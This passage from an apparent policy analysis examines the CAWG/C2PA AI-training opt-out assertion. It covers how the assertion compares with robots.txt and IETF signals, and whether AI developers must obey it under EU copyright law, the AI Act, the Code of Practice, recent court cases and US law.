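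Other groups have gone ahead without the IETF. *LAION Round 2*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post by an editor of the IETF vocabulary, notes that the network company Cloudflare and the publisher-backed Really Simple Licensing project both have an "ai-input" category. It argues that opt-outs can't work automatically at scale unless protocols share a vocabulary. That seems right, and CAWG could help by publishing a mapping from its four entries to the IETF's categories.

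### When two signals disagree

Suppose a photographer marks a picture "notAllowed" for generative training, and a magazine publishes it with the manifest intact. The magazine's robots.txt contains only `User-Agent: *` and `Allow: /`.

The robots.txt file allows the crawler to fetch the picture and contains nothing about training. The site's training preference is "unknown" under the IETF drafts, because there is no `Content-Usage` line, and the magazine has stated no preference under Kelley's proposal either. The assertion is the only signal about training, and it is a refusal. The signals don't conflict, because permission to crawl is not permission to train, so a developer who reads the manifest should leave the picture out of the training set.

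The magazine would contradict the photographer's refusal if it added `Content-Usage: train-ai=y`. CAWG's draft has no rule for signals outside the file. Under Keller and Thomson's IETF draft, a use is disallowed if any statement disallows it, unless the developer has another way to resolve the conflict, so the photographer's refusal would apply. But the draft also notes that a recipient doesn't know about preferences expressed by a method it hasn't implemented. A crawler that never opens manifests would find only the magazine's permission, and could train on the picture while fully complying with the IETF draft.

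The same rule works against a creator who wants to be included. If her picture is marked "allowed" but the magazine refuses, the refusal takes precedence, though a contract with her could override it.

Companies don't always follow the most restrictive signal. Microsoft will let a preference on a single page override the site's robots.txt. OpenAI hasn't explained what happens if a site's rule for its GPTBot crawler contradicts the new token, and Sasson advises operators to keep the two consistent.

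### One signal or several

The two kinds of signal can be used together, since each covers a gap in the other. A crawler can check a site-wide refusal before it downloads anything, and the refusal works even if the site strips metadata from its files. The assertion can travel with a picture to websites that its creator doesn't control. Illyes and Thomson describe their method as complementary to others, and IPTC recommends thirteen opt-out techniques to publishers in its March 2026 guidance.

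Having thirteen techniques also creates problems. Each takes work to set up and keep consistent, which a newspaper may manage but a freelance illustrator probably won't. Developers have to build software to read each one and decide what to do when they conflict. The EU-commissioned study found that developers face "heterogeneous and sometimes contradictory signals". The assertion is currently close to being a signal that no developer reads, which would add to a creator's work without protecting anything. For a creator who runs her own website, the robots.txt preference should come first, because four large developers have promised to read it. The assertion is worth adding if her software can do it in one step, or if her pictures mostly appear on other people's sites.

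A central registry might reduce the number of places developers have to look for opt-outs. The study considered an EU-wide registry built on ISCC fingerprints and found that it could be useful where metadata is missing or unreliable. It would supplement existing protocols, so developers would still have to check those too. Somebody would also have to keep the registry running, as Spawning's shows. In its December 2024 consultation, the UK government considered a "do not train" registry as one way to make a proposed opt-out system work. It has since shelved the opt-out plan, after respondents objected that individuals and small firms could not possibly opt out every copy of their work on every platform.

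According to Pinsent Masons, the EU registry would not decide who owns a work. A stranger could presumably register a refusal for someone else's photograph, as in Adobe's app. The real owner might lose a licensing deal before she got the entry removed.

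## Whether AI developers must obey it

A manifest does not stop a crawler from copying a picture marked "notAllowed" or a training program from reading its pixels. A developer has to obey the assertion only if a law, a contract or its own public promise requires it.

A stock agency could make respect for the assertion a condition of its licences, but a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a company whose crawler finds a picture on the open web usually hasn't. Adobe, with its checks in Firefly, and Spawning appear to be the only companies that have made promises about the assertion. Any broader obligation would have to come from the law, and the EU has gone furthest towards imposing one.

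### The EU's exception and its opt-out

Putting a picture into a training set means copying it, and under EU law copying normally needs the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining (TDM). Anyone with lawful access to a work, companies included, may copy it to analyse it automatically for information such as patterns and trends.

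Article 4(3) lets rightsholders opt out of the exception by expressly reserving the use of their works "in an appropriate manner". For works publicly available online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. A company that wants to mine a reserved work needs the rightsholder's permission. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* points out that Recital 105 of the AI Act confirms this for general-purpose models.

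Only a rightsholder can make the reservation, so a refusal that a stranger attaches to someone else's photograph has no legal effect. The reservation must also be express, so a photographer who leaves the relevant entries blank has reserved nothing. Universities and museums may ignore even a valid refusal when they mine for scientific research, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception with no opt-out.

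Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and complying with reservations under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive. A company that trains only a bicycle detector doesn't have this duty, though the directive still governs its copying in the EU. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

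Neither law mentions the assertion. The European Commission says the Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what Article 4(3) means, so a developer that ignores a "notAllowed" today risks a later ruling that the "notAllowed" was a valid reservation of rights.

The photographer would first have to find out that someone had used her picture. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but for scraped material the Commission's template only requires them to list the top 10% of domains, not individual files, so a small portfolio site may never appear. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains, but does not require it.

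### Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. Point (1)(b) extends the commitment to other "appropriate machine-readable protocols" and gives asset-based metadata as an example. The assertion is asset-based metadata, so it is at least the right kind of signal.

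A protocol can qualify if an international or European standardisation organisation adopts it, or if it is state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders across different cultural sectors, and generally agreed in a process that the EU facilitates.

The assertion fails the standards test under the usual EU definition, which covers only six bodies: ISO, IEC and ITU internationally, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe. Neither C2PA nor the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which CAWG belongs to, is one of them, so the move that Rosenthol announced in 2024 didn't change the result. The measure doesn't define the term, and one could argue for a looser reading because the Code relies on the IETF for robots.txt, and the IETF isn't one of the six either. JPEG Trust is already an international standard, and the German digital industry association Bitkom expects it to embed statements like CAWG's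 in image metadata. If it does, those statements might qualify without wide adoption.

On the other route, the assertion could fairly be called state of the art. Open Future told the Commission in January 2026 that the "C2PA TDM assertions" were part of a mature, well-documented specification and that developers could implement them. It also said they supported separate preferences for different kinds of mining and training. But adoption was limited, and six months later IPTC's crawl found the assertion on only one publisher's pictures, IPTC's own. There is also no general agreement on the assertion.

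A signatory can therefore ignore the assertion without breaking Measure 1.3, but may still breach copyright law. Paragraph 2 of the measure preserves rightsholders' freedom to reserve their rights in any appropriate manner, whether or not the protocol qualifies under point (1)(b). It also leaves copyright law in force for material that third parties scraped, so buying a ready-made dataset doesn't cancel the reservations in it.

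### The Commission's unfinished list

The Commission set out to decide which opt-out protocols count under the AI Act. It ran a survey, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, after extending the original deadline. The survey asked about seven solutions from a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office: TDMRep, "C2PA TDM Assertions", ai.txt, Spawning's registry, JPEG Trust, TDM·AI and the Open Rights Data Exchange. As C2PA pointed out that month, the name "C2PA TDM Assertions" was out of date.

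The Commission would then present a draft assessment at one workshop and seek general agreement at a second. After that, it planned to publish a final list and review it at least every two years. It also intended the list to guide developers who hadn't signed the Code.

The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026, and the Commission published a summary report soon afterwards, according to *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies. CEPIC's account of the survey results, *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, describes "strong disagreement". On 2 September, *Copyright & AI* reported that disagreement at the workshop had led the Commission to postpone the second one. It was published by the Disruptive Competition Project, the policy site of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA),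 whose members include Google and Meta.

No list seems to have appeared since. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission dated 19 October, still listed "no agreed standard" among the problems. The Commission has also begun reviewing the copyright directive itself, so the rules could change before anyone agrees on how to signal under the current ones. CCIA Europe's *In Pictures* (2026) predicts a "targeted initiative" on AI and copyright in early 2027.

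CCIA also complained that the Commission had kept technology companies' trade associations out of the workshops. The survey form partly supports this, since its list of eligible participants had a category for rightsholders' associations but none for associations of AI companies. But the Commission by default invited every AI developer that had signed the Code, so the largest ones could take part directly.

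### The case against the assertion

CCIA wrote that the Commission was paying particular attention to TDMRep and CAWG, and that both would be "entirely unworkable". Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) makes many of the same objections. Bitkom has more than 2,300 member companies, including most of the global technology firms, though some members also create content. Both associations have members that would bear the cost of reading the signals.

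Critics' most serious objection is that a signature doesn't show who owns a work. That is true, but robots.txt, which CCIA prefers, doesn't show ownership either. A magazine's web editor can set its rules without owning any of the pictures on the site. If a valid signal required proof of ownership, robots.txt would fail too.

CCIA adds that anyone can alter embedded metadata. This applies more to IPTC's property, which is unsigned, than to the assertion, where an alteration breaks the signature. Someone can still delete the whole manifest and sign a new one, so the signature protects against tampering only if developers check who signed.

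The associations are right that platforms routinely strip metadata. Open Future agrees, and concluded that the assertion was a valuable part of a wider system, particularly for media that stay within managed distribution channels, but insufficient by itself. Its response came from Paul Keller, who co-edits the IETF's vocabulary for AI preferences and so has a stake in another approach. The EU-wide fingerprint registry that the Commission's study examined could reconnect a stripped copy with its opt-out. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post on the study, adds that a rightsholder could later change her preference for every copy at once, which would answer the complaint that embedded statements become outdated. But the registry would keep the preference outside the file, and it doesn't exist yet.

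The industry papers don't address whether a refusal still binds developers once the manifest containing it has been stripped. Suppose the photographer publishes a signed picture with a refusal, a social network removes the manifest, and a crawler collects the stripped copy. Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of works, which suggests that her reservation covers every copy of the picture. But it would be hard to call the reservation machine-readable if no machine could find it in the copy the crawler collected. A court might well side with the developer unless a service for looking up missing manifests was in common use.

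The privacy objection is weaker, because a photographer can use CAWG's training assertion without its identity assertion. Bitkom fears that compulsory signing would make creators link personal identifiers to their works, and CCIA says C2PA left identity out after human rights groups warned of the danger to journalists and dissidents. Adobe's app does require a name or a connected account, but that is Adobe's choice. If a creator stays anonymous, however, a developer who wants a licence won't know whom to ask.

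Bitkom calls adoption "statistically non-existent" and cites fewer than 50 signed images, but doesn't say what the count covered. The figure may be far too low for the whole web, but IPTC's crawl supports Bitkom's conclusion about adoption. Low adoption also shows that Measure 1.3 is circular, because developers have no commitment to read the signal until photographers use it widely, which photographers have little reason to do while developers don't read it.

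CEPIC asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, which agencies have used for over 20 years, alongside C2PA, robots.txt and TDMRep. The Commission's seven solutions didn't include IPTC's property, though picture agencies probably know it better than the assertion. Either the property or the assertion would help a freelancer without a website. González Otero notes in *AI and copyright* that robots.txt is irrelevant when a work circulates by email, messaging or file-sharing services, and warns that an opt-out built only around websites would serve large companies better than individual creators.

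Both sides want clearer rules. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, defends the opt-out as a compromise but says it needs clear criteria for validity and standardised machine-readable reservations.

### What the Hamburg court required

In the leading case on what "machine-readable" means, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset, for downloading one of his stock photographs while compiling the dataset. The stock photo agency's website had terms of use, written in ordinary English, that prohibited automated programs. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION. It found that the terms were not a machine-readable reservation, judged by the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph.

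González Otero explains that the court required an automated process to be able to detect the reservation and act on it without human interpretation. Text that a computer can merely load does not meet this test. According to Keller on the Wolters Kluwer blog, LAION had argued on appeal that software must be able to find, understand and correctly classify a restriction.

A value of "notAllowed" under a fixed label should easily pass the interpretation part of this test, because software can compare two strings without interpreting English. A value of "constrained" with a paragraph of conditions would fail if a program had to take the conditions into account, although CAWG's default of treating it as a refusal gives the program a definite rule to follow. Detection is less certain, because open-source tools can read a manifest, but a court might ask whether crawlers at the time could realistically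 do so for billions of files. A program that finds a refusal of generative training must also determine whether that refusal covers the model it is about to train.

Other courts have applied different tests. González Otero reports that a Dutch court, in *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, also considered whether software could detect and process the reservation in practice, while a Danish court, in *BoligPortal v. ReData*, accepted a written policy on a web page. The assertion would probably satisfy the Danish approach if a crawler's operator could be expected to look inside files. The Hamburg judgment has gone to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the German test isn't final.

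### Like Company v Google

*Like Company v Google* is the Court of Justice's first generative AI case. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion, which proposes a solution to the judges, on 3 November 2026.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he didn't consider training an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. According to the Court's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he added for completeness that the TDM exception generally permits using protected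 works to train a large language model. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

If the Court agrees with the opinion, developers will have a stronger legal basis for training on works whose owners haven't opted out. Opt-outs would then matter more, because the exception applies only where nobody has validly reserved the use. But the opinion doesn't bind the Court, and the judges have only begun to deliberate. They could also decide the case without ruling on training.

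Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion rests on 34 premises about the market, 18 of them unsourced. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. The same doubt applies to a photographer who opts out. Her refusal gives her bargaining power only if the developer wants her particular picture, and leaving it out would make little difference to most training sets.

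### Whether Article 4 covers inference

The assertion's inference entry, `cawg.ai_inference`, fits Article 4 less well than the other entries do. Asking a model to list the objects in a photograph looks like TDM, which the directive defines as automated analysis that generates information. Giving the model the same photograph as a style reference for a new picture is harder to describe that way, because the user wants an image rather than information.

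If a use falls outside TDM, a refusal has no force under Article 4(3). But the Article 4 exception wouldn't cover the copying either, so the company or user would need permission or another exception even if the photographer hadn't opted out. She might therefore not need the opt-out.

Szpunar's analysis of retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages while answering a question, shows how differently the law may treat inference. He focused on whether the chatbot got round effective barriers such as a paywall, and whether its answer recognisably reused the article's expression to the point that readers no longer needed the original. A "notAllowed" entry in a manifest isn't such a barrier, though it might still help a publisher rebut a claim of implied consent, which the opinion also discusses. Measure 1.3 doesn't cover most inference, because it concerns crawling for TDM and for training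 models. A user who uploads a saved picture to a chatbot, for example, isn't crawling.

### The United States

American law has no statutory opt-out from TDM or AI training. Courts decide whether unlicensed training is fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A refusal in the file isn't one of these factors. A photographer might argue that marking her file "constrained" and including a contact address shows that she sells training licences and loses money when developers don't buy them. In 2025, however, two federal judges in California, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, rejected lost training fees as a relevant market harm.

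A more promising law is 17 U.S.C. § 1202, which protects "copyright management information". The definition includes the author's name, the terms and conditions for using the work, and links to such information, when they are conveyed with a copy of the work. A value of "notAllowed" for AI training reads naturally as a condition for use, and "constrained" with a link to a licence fits the definition even better. A developer could reply that the assertion expresses a preference rather than a term, or that nothing shows it came from the copyright owner. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

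Even if the assertion qualifies, § 1202 wouldn't require anyone to obey it. The section prohibits removing or altering the information, so a developer who trained on the picture and left the manifest alone wouldn't breach it, though one whose software discarded the manifest while resizing the picture might. The photographer would then have to prove that the removal was intentional, and that the developer knew or had reasonable grounds to know it would enable or conceal infringement. If the training was fair use, there may have been no infringement.

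In a similar case, *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose property-listing software stripped metadata from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company because the photographers hadn't shown that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the stripping would lead to infringement. An AI developer that read the assertion before discarding it would be in a worse position than CoreLogic, which gives cautious developers a perverse incentive not to read the assertion.

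The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promised to honour the assertion and then trained on marked pictures could face a case even if the training was fair use.
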